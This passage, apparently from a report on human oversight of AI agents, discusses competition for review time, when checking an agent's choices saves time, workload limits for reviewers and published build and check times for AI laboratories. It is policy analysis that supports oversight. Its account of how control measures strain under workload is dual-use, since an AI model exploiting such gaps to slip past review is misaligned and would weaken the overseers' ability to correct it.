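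Both methods take up the person's time, as approval prompts do, so asking about every doubtful case can't make instructions nearly as exact as a setpoint. Loose instructions are most acceptable where someone can judge and correct the result soon afterwards.

### Competition for the time to review

A supervisor with clear authority still needs time to use it, and competitors may not wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an AI company can slow its own work but not that of other companies. Gardhouse and colleagues note that establishing effective oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work alone. The simulation by Yan and colleagues shows a similar pressure within a single project, where raising the cost of human control is enough to shift most of the work to the AI.

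Some review can save more time than it takes. Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check the library an agent has chosen, one choice in twenty is bad, and a bad choice takes 16 hours to undo. If the check catches every bad choice, it saves 48 minutes on average. A company has a commercial reason to make such checks only when it would bear the losses itself.

For other cases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If two reviewers can each handle 30 requests an hour and the agents send 90, the company would have to pause enough agents to cut requests by a third. Without the limit, the reviewers would have to cut their time per request from two minutes to 80 seconds to keep up. The document also advises reserving some decisions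 for people so that they stay engaged and practiced.

A workload limit protects review only in the companies that adopt it. An exchange, by contrast, imposes trading halts on everyone who trades there. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to come under a similar outside authority eventually, first by contract and then by law. As a first step, they ask each laboratory to publish who can stop a decision, how long it takes to build a system, and how long it takes to check one. They reviewed fifty older control mechanisms, including referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

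The two published times could show that checking is falling seriously behind building. If a laboratory finished a new system every four weeks and checked the systems one after another for six weeks each, it would finish checking the sixth just as it finished building the tenth. A laboratory can publish these times even under competition, because doing so doesn't require it to slow down. But it could also report a longer delay every month and keep building.
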